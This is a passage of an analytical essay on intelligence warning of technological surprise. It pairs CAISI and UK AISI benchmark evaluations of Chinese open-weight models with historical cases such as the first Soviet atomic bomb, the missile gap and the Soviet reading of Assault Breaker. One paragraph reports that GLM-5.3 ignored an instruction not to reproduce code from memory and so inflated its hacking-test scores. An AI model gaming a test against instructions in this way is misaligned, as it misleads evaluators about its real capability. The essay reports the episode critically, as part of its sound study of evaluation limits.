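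Training a model produces no signal comparable to a missile's telemetry. Outsiders can observe some of the data centre's heat and power use, but neither reveals what the model has learned. A closed model sold online is more like a foreign radar, since outsiders cannot inspect its internals but can probe it and record its responses.

### Testing Chinese open-weight models

An open-weight model resembles captured equipment but is in some ways easier to study. CAISI can copy the file and test it thousands of times without wearing it out, all within days of release. However, the weights are harder to interpret than the parts of an aircraft. Engineers can learn the model's size and design from the file, but they must run it to find out what it can do.

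CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the evaluation's design and scores for GLM-5.2, a model released in June 2026 by the Beijing company Z.ai, also called Zhipu. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on servers it rented, using Z.ai's recommended settings. It first reproduced two of the company's published results to check that it had set the model up properly.

ExploitBench, one of the two hacking tests, uses 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web programs. The model receives a vulnerable copy and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can within 300 messages. The other hacking test, CTF-Archive, has 285 difficult hacking puzzles. In PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, the model must rewrite a software tool in another programming language. The scores below are percentages.

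| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (hacking) | 21.4 | n/a | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking) | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (software, private) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

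The Chinese models almost match the American ones in school mathematics but fall far behind in hacking and on the private software test. Easy tests leave the best models little room to pull ahead, and answers to public tests can leak into training data. An analyst who looked only at the bottom rows would conclude that the gap had nearly closed.

CAISI combines such results with a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. It then finds the values that best fit all the scores and converts them to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. CAISI rated GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that the Chinese model solves half the time,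 the American model should succeed about 93% of the time.

The evaluators express a gap in months by finding the American model that the Chinese one most resembles and comparing their release dates. GLM-5.2 came out six months after the American model it matched overall, but only four months after the one it matched in hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested it separately, put it four months behind on narrow hacking tasks and seven months behind on longer simulated attacks. An estimate of the gap therefore needs to specify the skill being measured.

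CAISI and UK AISI also tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). In another test, the evaluators gave Kimi K3 a foothold in a deliberately vulnerable simulated company network, with a 32-step route to the objective. It completed the route in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed.

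The latest CAISI assessment, dated 17 September 2026, covers Z.ai's GLM-5.3. NIST called it the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity tasks so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Tests by Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, were consistent with that estimate. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos, whose preview version Anthropic had announced about four months before GLM-5.3 came out.

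High test scores can overstate a model's skill. The security company Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so anyway. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined in one test. Such a model might do much worse against software it had never seen, such as the software in many military systems.

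The evaluators also answer to political leaders. When CAISI released its first study of DeepSeek in 2025, NIST published a statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that "American AI dominates". When CAISI's chart showed the American lead widening in 2026, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* disputed this, citing an independent index that showed a roughly constant gap. Unlike the producers of classified estimates, CAISI publishes enough of its method for outsiders to challenge it, but anyone using its results for warning should still compare them with other measurements.

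### What a public model cannot reveal about a secret one

An openly released AI model may be weaker than the version its developer keeps, so testing it can reveal less about a rival's capabilities than inspecting an aircraft flown in by a defector. Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro because it did not want an open release to advance the frontier of cyber capability. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that the public version scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking test, while a similar version without these precautions scored 90.5%. Nobody has independently verified the figures. If they are correct, the version Moonshot kept failed half as often as the public one. China has also drafted export controls on some AI hacking tools, which could make public models an even poorer guide to what the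 country's developers have.

A public model's score is therefore best read as a minimum estimate of what an armed force could get from it. CAISI did not test copies of GLM-5.2 with the trained-in refusals removed, and an armed force would have no reason to keep them. The refusals probably had little effect on the ExploitBench score, because GLM-5.2 never refused on the ten tasks that CAISI checked for them. The limits on effort could matter more. An armed force could allow a model far more than 300 messages, give it better tools, or train it further on classified records of foreign networks. Small changes in setup affect even simple tests. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower in mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai supplied.

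The V-2 dispute suggests a further weakness in CAISI's tests, which reflect the skills that American developers and security researchers value and the usual American ways of running a model. A rival short of compute might get a military result another way, such as by putting a small specialised model in each drone, and still get mediocre scores on all the tests.

The scores also don't help much with the last step of technical intelligence, which is estimating the date and the numbers. Both depend on the compute, networks and operators that Mitre listed, and testing the weights measures none of these. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Its report has an annex on Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyberspace force, followed by a classified annex. Evidence of ties between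 a developer and a military comes from contracts, personnel and intercepted communications.

### What Washington has asked its agencies to do

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, asks CAISI to evaluate the capabilities of American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. It also tells the intelligence agencies to work with the Energy Department, CAISI and the White House to collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that may affect national security. It separately instructs the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence to keep comparing how far American and rival security establishments have adopted AI, which is the closest of these assignments to tracking fielded capability.

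Congress added to this in the defence authorisation act of December 2025, which created a Pentagon steering committee on the future of AI whose work covers rivals' progress towards AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) went further, proposing a specialised body to track adversaries' AI, but only as part of a government-run AGI project that does not exist.

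CAISI's GLM-5.3 assessment shows that it is doing its share of the work. The intelligence agencies' share is secret, so outsiders cannot judge how well they do it. Even the results of public testing have sometimes been slow to reach anyone who could use them. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 model within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results then stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them. By contrast, the joint assessment of Kimi K3 was published seven days after the model's release.

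## Why warnings about technology have often failed

CAISI's test results on DeepSeek R1, which stayed inside the government for months, illustrate how a state can hold the right evidence and gain nothing from it. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) is the classic study of such a case. Before Japan attacked the American fleet in December 1941, the United States could read secret Japanese codes and usually predict Japan's diplomatic moves. Wohlstetter called evidence that pointed to the attack *signals* and evidence that was irrelevant or pointed elsewhere *noise*. The signals are easy to pick out in hindsight, but in 1941 they were mixed with reports that made an attack on the Soviet Union or Southeast Asia look at least as likely.

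Noise helps to explain why analysts misunderstand evidence, but a warning can also fail because collectors never get the evidence, because leaders do not believe the analysts, or because leaders believe them and do nothing. The CIA scholar Jack Davis (2003) describes this last kind of failure in the months before 11 September 2001. Intelligence agencies had said clearly and often that a major al-Qaeda attack inside the United States was increasingly likely, and many responsible officials believed them. The government still did not take protective measures that matched the threat, which would have cost money, inconvenienced people and upset special interests. The economist Thomas Schelling had described this reluctance in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, which SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) quotes. He wrote that people struggle to rise to the occasion "until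 they are sure it is the occasion", and that by then it is usually too late.

### A late estimate: the first Soviet atomic bomb

American analysts spent nearly three years estimating when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb, and their estimates became less accurate over that time. In *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, the CIA historian Donald Steury (2005) traces the estimates up to the week of the test. A collection of declassified papers edited by Burr (2009) adds an estimate from three weeks after the test.

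| Date of estimate | Forecast date of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| 15 December 1947 | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| 6 July 1948 | Most probably mid-1953, with a remote possibility of mid-1950 |
| 24 August 1949 | Unchanged |
| 20 September 1949 | Most probably mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949.

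The analysts were physicists and engineers, many of them from the American wartime bomb project, who had hoped to follow Soviet progress through published papers. Soviet secrecy made that impossible, so they turned to the supply of uranium, which they thought they could measure. Prewar geological surveys indicated that the Soviet Union had little good ore. Some of the ore it used was only 1–2% uranium, whereas the United States had a near-monopoly on ore that was at least half uranium. Western governments were also restricting exports of relevant equipment. The analysts concluded that the Soviet project had to be slow.

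The best evidence against this conclusion came from a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany. In December 1946 an engineer reported that the works had begun making very pure calcium, which can separate uranium metal from its ore. By mid-January it was shipping 30 tons a month, when the whole United States made three to five tons a year. Steury sees no possible non-nuclear use for that much calcium of that purity. Shipping papers later showed three rail cars of it leaving for a uranium plant at Elektrostal, near Moscow.

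Calculations based on the calcium suggested that the Soviets could be making as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month. At that rate, the 2,200 tons that analysts thought the Soviets had in reserve would last about three years. A June 1947 report acknowledged that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but judged that the known ore could not support them. The analysts trusted the geology over the calcium, but the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals that the prewar surveys had not shown.

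American analysts also explained away other evidence of Soviet progress toward a bomb. A declassified estimate of July 1949, published by the National Security Archive, mentions a completed Soviet plant that appeared to be for extracting plutonium. The analysts suggested that the Soviets might have built it before they had anything to extract, as the Americans had done during the war. They also based their timetable for a Soviet bomb on American experience. But the Soviets had advantages that the Americans had lacked, including knowing for certain that a bomb would work. Burr writes that espionage saved them a year or two.

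The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that the estimate had been wrong by only "a few months". That was true of the earliest possible date in the June 1947 report, January 1950, which was about four months late, but the "most probable" date was late by almost four years. A government that had planned around the earlier date would have been much better prepared.

Part of the government had prepared for an early test. In September 1947 General Eisenhower, then Army chief of staff, assigned the air force to detect foreign nuclear activity, and an interim network was operating routinely by the spring of 1949. On 3 September a WB-29 weather aircraft flew from Japan to Alaska with filters that caught dust from the air. A Geiger counter in Alaska showed that the filters were radioactive. This was the network's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the first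 111. A person who wrongly warned of war that often would lose credibility, but the network could tolerate false alarms because checking an alert took only more flights and some laboratory work.

The laboratories could date the explosion because a nuclear blast produces radioactive isotopes in known proportions, and each decays at its own rate. If two isotopes start in the ratio *R*₀ and decay at the rates λ₁ and λ₂, a chemist who measures their ratio *R* in the dust can calculate the time since the explosion as ln(*R*₀/*R*)/(λ₁ − λ₂). Weather specialists also traced the air mass backwards, and the navy found debris in rainwater. The scientists concluded that the Soviets had set off a plutonium bomb in the last days of August. President Truman announced the explosion on 23 September.

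The filters detected the Soviet atomic bomb only after it had been tested, but they gave warning before the Soviet Union had a nuclear force. It had only a handful of deliverable weapons by the end of 1951. The US Air Force then made the opposite mistake, estimating in October 1949 that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the north-western United States. The first Soviet thermonuclear test, in August 1953, came only nine months after the American one and shocked Washington again, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*.

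### False estimates: the German bomb and the missile gap

People who assume that a rival will follow their own path can also see a threat that doesn't exist. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton, who led the reactor research in Chicago, reasoned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. In August 1943 the Los Alamos physicists Hans Bethe and Edward Teller wrote to their director, Robert Oppenheimer, that Germany might have material for a large number of bombs by the end of the year, or might be making two a month.

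Germany never built an atomic bomb, or even a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. Its last attempt at a reactor, in a cave at Haigerloch in early 1945, was too small to work. The fear of a German bomb had a reasonable basis, because German chemists had discovered fission in 1938 and Germany controlled uranium mines and a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, a material used in reactors. These facts were evidence of interest and access, but the analysts had almost no evidence of the scale of the work.

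Rudolf Peierls, a physicist working for Britain, looked for signs of a large German atomic bomb project by checking German lecture lists. He found that most physicists were still teaching their usual subjects in their usual places, which would be odd if a large secret project had recruited them. By January 1944 British intelligence had concluded that Germany was not doing large-scale work. That autumn the Americans flew aircraft over Germany to sample the air for xenon, a gas that reactors release, and found none. They accepted the British conclusion only in November 1944, after a mission in captured Strasbourg read the papers of a leading German physicist. With so much at stake, a false alarm was probably better than missing a real bomb project, but this one lasted more than two years after Germany had decided against an all-out effort.

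The mistaken fear of a missile gap in 1957–61 is harder to excuse. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, before the United States had tested one successfully. In a National Intelligence Estimate of August 1958, the American agencies jointly judged that the Soviets could probably have 100 such missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. In August 1960, forecasts for mid-1961 ranged from the army and navy's 50 launchers to the air force's 200. In September 1961, after new satellites had photographed much more of the country, the agencies cut their figure to between 10 and 25. The Soviets actually had about four operational launchers, not counting the pads at the test range.

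Readers took the 1958 figures for what Soviet factories could produce as a forecast of what they would produce. The first Soviet missile was enormous and took many hours to prepare for launch, so Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, bought very few and waited for a better design, while boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. American U-2 spy planes had found no deployed missiles, but they had covered only part of the country, so the lack of sightings was not a true negative in Grabo's sense.

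The agencies' interests may also have influenced their forecasts. The air force wanted more missiles and bombers and gave the highest forecasts, while the army and navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. In March 1961, six months before the agencies withdrew their figures, he asked Congress for more missiles and more submarines to carry them.

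### Concealment inside civilian institutions: Soviet biological weapons

Satellites could settle the missile question because a launch site has no civilian use. The Soviet biological weapons programme was much easier to disguise. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning germ weapons and then expanded its work on them, largely through Biopreparat, which it set up soon afterwards. Biopreparat ran civilian institutes and factories that made vaccines and other medical products. The fermenters that grow bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and the building looks the same from above in either case.

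Western agencies had their clearest clue in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory the agencies already suspected. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Declassified CIA papers show that analysts were considering a weapons accident by that October. But anthrax does spread through meat, livestock in the region had it, and some respected outside scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. One of them, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, led a team to Sverdlovsk in 1992 and mapped where the victims had been on the day of the suspected release. Nearly all had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

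Even a correct reading of Sverdlovsk would have exposed only an accident at one military site, not the civilian network. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, revealed the network's extent when he defected to Britain in October 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, defected in 1992 and said that it had employed more than 30,000 people. Defectors have reasons to make their information sound important, so his figure may be too high, but President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the programme had existed.

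The main failure here was in collecting intelligence. For years analysts suspected that the programme existed but did not learn its size, and they could not determine from remote sensors what was growing in the tanks. Secret military work at an AI company would be even harder to expose, because the company's real commercial business would probably be much larger than the military part.

### A misread development: DeepSeek in January 2025

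DeepSeek's R1 model came as a shock even though the company had published its work. The Chinese company released R1 on 20 January 2025 and claimed results comparable to those of leading Western models for a fraction of the cost. FDD's *‘AI’s Sputnik Moment’* (2025) takes its title from the investor Marc Andreessen, who compared R1 to the first satellite. A week after the release, the chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value in a day, as Charles Mok describes in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. Meyer (2025) reported in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* that the new administration appeared as surprised as investors were. Mint's *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models* (2025) quotes Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, as saying that the intelligence agencies were also "caught off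 guard".

Much about DeepSeek was public before it surprised Washington. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article, cites Chinese press profiles from 2023 that described the company's pursuit of AGI, and several articles by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Some Pentagon employees had reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot by the autumn of 2024. The company previewed R1 that November and released V3, the model R1 was built on, in December. Tim Fist told a congressional committee that DeepSeek's research was public and its reliance on American chips known. He compared the episode to Huawei's 2023 smartphone, whose advanced Chinese-made chip had also surprised Washington. From the New World's *How DC Missed DeepSeek* says its writer heard nobody in Washington mention the company in 2024. That is one person's memory, but it is consistent with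 the officials' reactions.

Much of the shock came from a misread cost figure. DeepSeek's paper on V3 put the final training run at about $5.6 million, based on an assumed rental price for the chips, and said this excluded earlier research and experiments. Many commentators compared the figure with American companies' total spending. CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* also rejected the satellite comparison, because DeepSeek still depended on American hardware and no single launch would decide the competition.

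Whether American intelligence failed is still in dispute. The Cipher Brief's article infers from officials' surprise that the agencies never gave a proper warning, though it concedes that the agencies' work is classified and that the signs are clearer in hindsight. The inference is weak because officials may not have read what the agencies sent them. Warner's remark is better evidence because his committee oversees the agencies, but it doesn't show that they misjudged a military threat. R1 was a commercial product, and an agency watching for weapons could reasonably have ranked it low.

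OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan said the company had told senior officials that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. The Washington Times (2025) contrasts that belief with DeepSeek's rapid advance, but the dates do not clearly refute it. DeepSeek's R1 came out about four months after the preview of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, and about six weeks after the finished version. Officials who took even the six-month figure seriously could have expected a Chinese equivalent by the spring of 2025. The public record best fits a failure, outside a small group of specialists, to understand what the available evidence meant, and it offers little support for the charge that intelligence collectors missed something.

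### Betts and Handel on the limits of reform

After a surprise, governments usually reorganise their intelligence agencies. The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that reorganisation can reduce failures but cannot eliminate them, because a cure for one error tends to encourage another. An agency that demands hard proof will be caught out again, as US intelligence was by the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. An agency that assumes the worst will report threats that don't exist, such as the missile gap, and leaders who have spent money responding to a few false alarms will stop listening. An official devil's advocate can challenge the consensus, but colleagues soon learn to treat the challenge as a ritual. New procedures also cannot make ambiguous evidence clear, give a president more time, or reduce a president's preconceptions.

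Betts concluded that states should build defences that can survive a failed warning. But his argument does not establish how often warnings must fail. After American analysts switched from prewar geology to satellite photographs, they could better answer the questions that photographs could settle, and some of the errors of 1949 and 1958 would have been much harder to make ten years later.

Michael Handel, who helped to found the academic study of intelligence, similarly argued in *The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise* (1977) that more information does not necessarily bring better warning. His later *Technological Surprise in War* opens with a complaint that inventors don't know what soldiers want and soldiers don't know what science could provide. Handel counted a weapon as a technological surprise if the victim either did not know about it or had no countermeasure ready,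 so a state could receive an accurate warning and still be surprised.

In April 1915, a German deserter told French officers near Ypres about gas cylinders in the trenches opposite and showed them his protective mask. They did little with the information. On 22 April, in the first large German gas attack, chlorine opened a gap several kilometres wide in the Allied line. But the German high command had regarded the attack as an experiment and had too few reserves nearby to exploit the gap, and Allied troops had improvised masks within days. An attacker who doubts or misunderstands a new weapon can waste the surprise, and this should also apply to AI tools that officers have never used in combat.

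### Correct warnings and the biased sample

A list of famous warning failures cannot show how often warning fails, because it leaves out the cases where warning succeeded. The CIA's training material *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013) has this weakness because it draws its lessons from more than two dozen cases between 1939 and 2010, all of them surprises. These cases can show what the victims had in common, such as a fear of raising false alarms, but not whether analysts who gave correct warnings had the same habits.

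US intelligence agencies correctly warned of Sputnik, the launch to which Andreessen compared R1. A National Intelligence Estimate of March 1957 said that the Soviet Union could put a satellite into orbit that year and would probably make a major effort to be first. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October. The White House had received the estimate, but President Eisenhower's administration had not foreseen how alarmed the American public would be, and the public had no access to the estimate.

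*Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) proposes scoring a warning by degrees on three dimensions. The analytical dimension covers whether the warning was accurate, clear and early. The process dimension covers whether it reached the right people, and the political dimension covers whether they were receptive and responded. Sputnik would score well on the first two and poorly on the third, a difference that a single verdict of success or failure would hide. The Soviet bomb would score poorly on analysis, although the decision to build the detection network was a good response to a danger that the analysts played down. DeepSeek cannot be scored reliably on analysis or process while the agencies' reports remain secret.

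Ikani tried the scheme on three cases, using 23 public records: Britain's warnings of COVID-19, Russian interference in the 2016 American election, and the European Union's warnings before Russia annexed Crimea. She chose well-documented crises, none of which involved a new weapon. Her scheme describes each case more fully, but the person scoring it still knows the outcome, and the cases are still drawn only from events that went badly.

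A fairer test scores every forecast an organisation makes. David Mandel and Alan Barnes did this in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014) with 1,514 forecasts by Canadian government analysts. The analysts were good at telling events that would happen from events that would not, and if anything their stated probabilities were too cautious. However, most of the questions were about foreign politics, and many were probably easy.

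In 2018, Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti assessed forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. They judged the overall accuracy to be quite high, and higher for technologies that gather and process information than for those that produce physical effects. That is mildly encouraging for AI. But the forecasters were predicting the general direction of technology over a generation, mostly from open sources, rather than the year in which a particular rival's secret project would succeed. There is still no comparable set of scored forecasts for that question.

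## How the Soviet Union recognised the American reconnaissance-strike complex

In the late 1970s Soviet officers concluded that the United States was learning to link sensors, computerised command systems and precision weapons so that a force could find targets and hit them quickly at long range. They called this combination a *reconnaissance-strike complex* and predicted that it would change conventional war. Few American officers expected this at the time, but the Soviet forecast was broadly right. Assault Breaker, a programme that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started in 1978, particularly alarmed the Soviets.

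### How Assault Breaker worked

The Soviet army planned to attack Western Europe in successive waves, or echelons. The first would break open NATO's defences, and the second, waiting far behind it, would drive through the gaps. NATO had fewer tanks, and American officials doubted that European governments would approve the use of nuclear weapons in time to stop a breakthrough. The Americans wanted a non-nuclear way to destroy the second echelon before it reached the front.

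Tanks on the march are hard to hit at long range because they keep moving after a sensor finds them. A column driving at 20 kilometres an hour covers more than three kilometres in ten minutes. Assault Breaker's best homing weapon could search a strip up to a kilometre wide and several kilometres long, so if it was aimed using a report much more than ten minutes old, it might search an empty stretch of road. A more accurate missile would not solve this, so the Americans had to shorten the delay between seeing the tanks and striking them, which meant connecting equipment that different services owned.

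In the planned system, an aircraft flying behind NATO lines would detect moving vehicles with a radar called Pave Mover. A ground centre would compare the radar picture with other reports and order a launch. The missile would start out under its own guidance, and the radar aircraft would track both the missile and the tanks and correct the missile's course in flight. The missile would release small weapons, called submunitions, over the target area. One type would glide while scanning the ground with a heat sensor, and dive into any tank it found. Another, called Skeet, would fire a metal slug into the tank from about 100 metres away.

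In 1981 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that Pentagon officials believed the system could destroy enough vehicles within a few hours to stop Warsaw Pact reinforcements from exploiting a breakthrough. The preliminary estimate of its purchase cost was about $5.3 billion.

The tests gave much weaker support for these hopes. Engineers tried the parts separately and then in combination, ending with missile shots at White Sands in New Mexico in late 1982. Several shots failed. In the last shot, five heat-seeking submunitions each hit a different tank, but the tanks were parked and a ground radar stood in for the airborne one. The Skeets hit nothing in the final tests. DARPA also ran out of time to include the computer system that was supposed to merge reports from different sensors. An army general told Congress that engineers still had to shrink the heat sensor to fit in a missile's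 warhead. DARPA's director, Robert Fossum, had worried from the start that the system was fragile, because so many unproven parts had to work together in combat.

The system that the Soviets feared never entered service in its planned form, because neither the army nor the air force adopted all of it. The army would have had to rely on air force radar, the air force would have had to find targets for the army, and the missiles would have competed for money with new tanks and fighters. The services instead took the parts they wanted. The radar led to an aircraft called JSTARS, and the missile work led to the army's ATACMS, which entered service with bomblets for soft targets such as air-defence sites. The army cancelled a version with tank-hunting submunitions in 2003. DARPA's own short history, *Assault Breaker*, reasonably counts both JSTARS and the army missile among the programme's successes.

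### What Soviet analysts saw

The fullest account of the Soviet side is Dima Adamsky's *The Culture of Military Innovation* (2010). Adamsky, an Israeli scholar of strategy, used Soviet military journals to trace how officers' thinking developed.

According to Farley (2010), in *Revolution in Military Affairs and Network Centric Warfare*, the Soviets decided after the 1973 Arab-Israeli war that precision weapons fired from a distance threatened to erase the usual distinction between attack and defence, since both sides could now strike deep in the other's rear. Soviet journals began covering the American discussion of deep strikes almost as soon as it started in the mid-1970s. In 1978 Soviet military intelligence warned that NATO might be about to spring a technological surprise, and drew special attention to strikes on the second echelon.

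Two journals then published an unprecedented number of articles on Western technology. The articles described precise sensors, longer-range weapons, and the automated command equipment that connected them. By early 1980 the writers clearly understood that NATO could use these together to hit forces far behind the front. The General Staff's classified journal also discussed the doctrines that might follow. NATO received the final proposals for its plan to attack Soviet follow-on forces only in October 1981, and the US Army published its version, AirLand Battle, a year later. Soviet officers had already worked out much of the logic of both by reading Western debates and studying NATO exercises.

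Much of the evidence was public. William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, told Congress in 1978 that precision weapons could revolutionise warfare and would move the competition into an area where the United States had a lasting advantage. Officials described the Assault Breaker tests, including some of the failures, in open hearings. The Soviets also bought and stole Western microelectronics on a large scale, which helped them understand and copy components, but there was no finished reconnaissance-strike complex to steal.

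### The theory that gave the clues a meaning

Soviet officers interpreted these clues with a theory of *military-technical revolution*, which held that new technology sometimes changes the nature of war abruptly instead of gradually improving existing forces. They had already identified two such changes in the twentieth century, the first produced by engines and aircraft and the second by nuclear weapons and missiles. In the mid-1970s they declared that a third had begun, driven by microelectronics, sensors and precision weapons. Once the General Staff accepted this, its theorists were expected to work out what it meant for tactics, organisation and strategy.

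The Soviets could also draw on the theory of *deep operations*, which Marshal Tukhachevsky and others had developed in the 1930s. In a deep operation, an army strikes the whole depth of an enemy's position at once instead of fighting through it line by line. The Soviets therefore already knew why simultaneous deep strikes would matter, and they recognised the American programmes as a new means of carrying them out. They first mentioned a related idea, the *reconnaissance-fire complex*, in 1979.

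The Soviets and the Americans each credited the other with inventing the reconnaissance-strike complex. The Soviet military dictionary listed it as a foreign term, while American specialists thought it was a purely Soviet concept with no Western equivalent. The Americans had built most of the parts without a general theory of the system they formed.

Adamsky attributes this difference to culture. Soviet officers started from a general theory of war and fitted new equipment into it, while Americans treated military problems as engineering problems and saw each new weapon as a better tool for an existing job. The historian Azar Gat objects that the American and NATO doctrines took shape in the same years as the Soviet theory, so the Americans had hardly overlooked the weapons' importance. Adamsky replies that most Americans saw the weapons as a way to make existing forces more effective, not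 as a reason to reorganise them.

Simpler explanations also fit the evidence. The second echelon was a Soviet formation, so Soviet officers had a strong reason to think through a weapon that targeted it. The Soviet Union also had thousands of people in its academies and General Staff studying future war, while the American office doing the most comparable work had about a dozen.

### Ogarkov's argument and the Soviet response

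Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, who became chief of the General Staff in 1977, was the theory's most powerful supporter. In May 1984 he argued in *Krasnaya Zvezda*, the armed forces' newspaper, that nuclear arsenals had grown so large that neither side could disarm the other by striking first, and that building more would add little. Conventional weapons, he wrote, were changing much faster. Automated reconnaissance-strike complexes, long-range precision weapons, unmanned aircraft and electronic control systems could make conventional weapons at least ten times as destructive, bringing their effects close to those of weapons of mass destruction. Barry Watts, a former member of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, cites this remark in CSBA's *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs* (2011) to show what the Soviet theorists expected.

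By then the General Staff had been preparing a response for several years. It included building Soviet reconnaissance-strike complexes and changing how the army attacked. The second did not depend on catching up in electronics. The army would send reinforced armoured divisions deep into NATO territory early in the war, rather than hold all its follow-on forces in the rear, where NATO planned to hit them. These divisions would disrupt headquarters and supply lines, and would be harder to hit because they were mixed in with NATO's own forces.

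The army rehearsed these *operational manoeuvre groups* in its Zapad exercise of 1981. In another Zapad exercise two years later, it assumed that both sides had precision weapons, and troops practised defending against NATO's complexes, attacking them and commanding their own. From 1984 the Soviets also held very large exercises in strategic defence, partly because they had concluded that a defender with long-range weapons could break up an attack before it started.

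Outsiders could read the same preparations as plans for aggression. *Ogarkov Tells How Soviets Can Win War in Europe*, a press analysis the CIA kept on file, presented the marshal as the designer of a rapid conventional offensive that could defeat NATO without nuclear weapons. The manoeuvre groups fit that description, but the journals Adamsky studied show officers worried about losing their existing advantage. An army that planned to defend itself by attacking can have both the offensive plans and the worry.

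### The idea returns to Washington

American intelligence noticed the Soviet discussion early. In 1974 the CIA translated and distributed a major Soviet book on technical progress and the revolution in military affairs. In the early 1980s it correctly described the complexes that the Soviets were trying to build, including their sensors, command systems and long-range weapons. But American intelligence predicted that Soviet military power would improve gradually in the 1980s. Analysts thought the Soviets were exaggerating, and did not expect the new technologies, individually or together, to revolutionise warfare in the foreseeable future.

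A few people took the theory more seriously, including General William Odom and Albert Wohlstetter, the strategist married to Roberta Wohlstetter. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Office of Net Assessment from 1973, was the most persistent. *Net assessment* compares two rivals' strengths and weaknesses over the long term, including how each side sees the contest. Marshall read Soviet writings rather than official summaries of them, and he paid for interviews with Soviet émigrés, whom the intelligence agencies generally ignored as biased. He wanted to know how a Soviet officer would calculate the military balance, because an American might calculate it differently.

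Marshall's office also concluded that, because the Soviets seemed so concerned about reconnaissance-strike complexes, the United States should invest more in them to increase that concern. Marshall recalls this in his foreword to *The Military-Technical Revolution* (Krepinevich, 2002), the published edition of a study that Andrew Krepinevich completed in July 1992 while he was an army officer on Marshall's staff.

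Marshall had asked Krepinevich to find out whether the Soviets were right. Krepinevich concluded that they probably were, but he thought new technology alone did not make a revolution. Armed forces also had to build the technology into military systems, find new ways to fight with them, and reorganise. His model was Germany in 1940, which had made better use of tanks, aircraft and radios than enemies who also had them. He expected the new revolution to take decades and thought it might eventually make forces at least ten times as effective. Marshall's office later preferred the phrase *revolution in military affairs*, also a Soviet one, because readers kept assuming the original term referred only to equipment.

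The main dates show how far the recognition preceded the capability:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1978 | DARPA starts Assault Breaker, and Soviet military intelligence warns of a possible NATO surprise |
| Late 1982 | In the last Assault Breaker test, submunitions hit five parked tanks |
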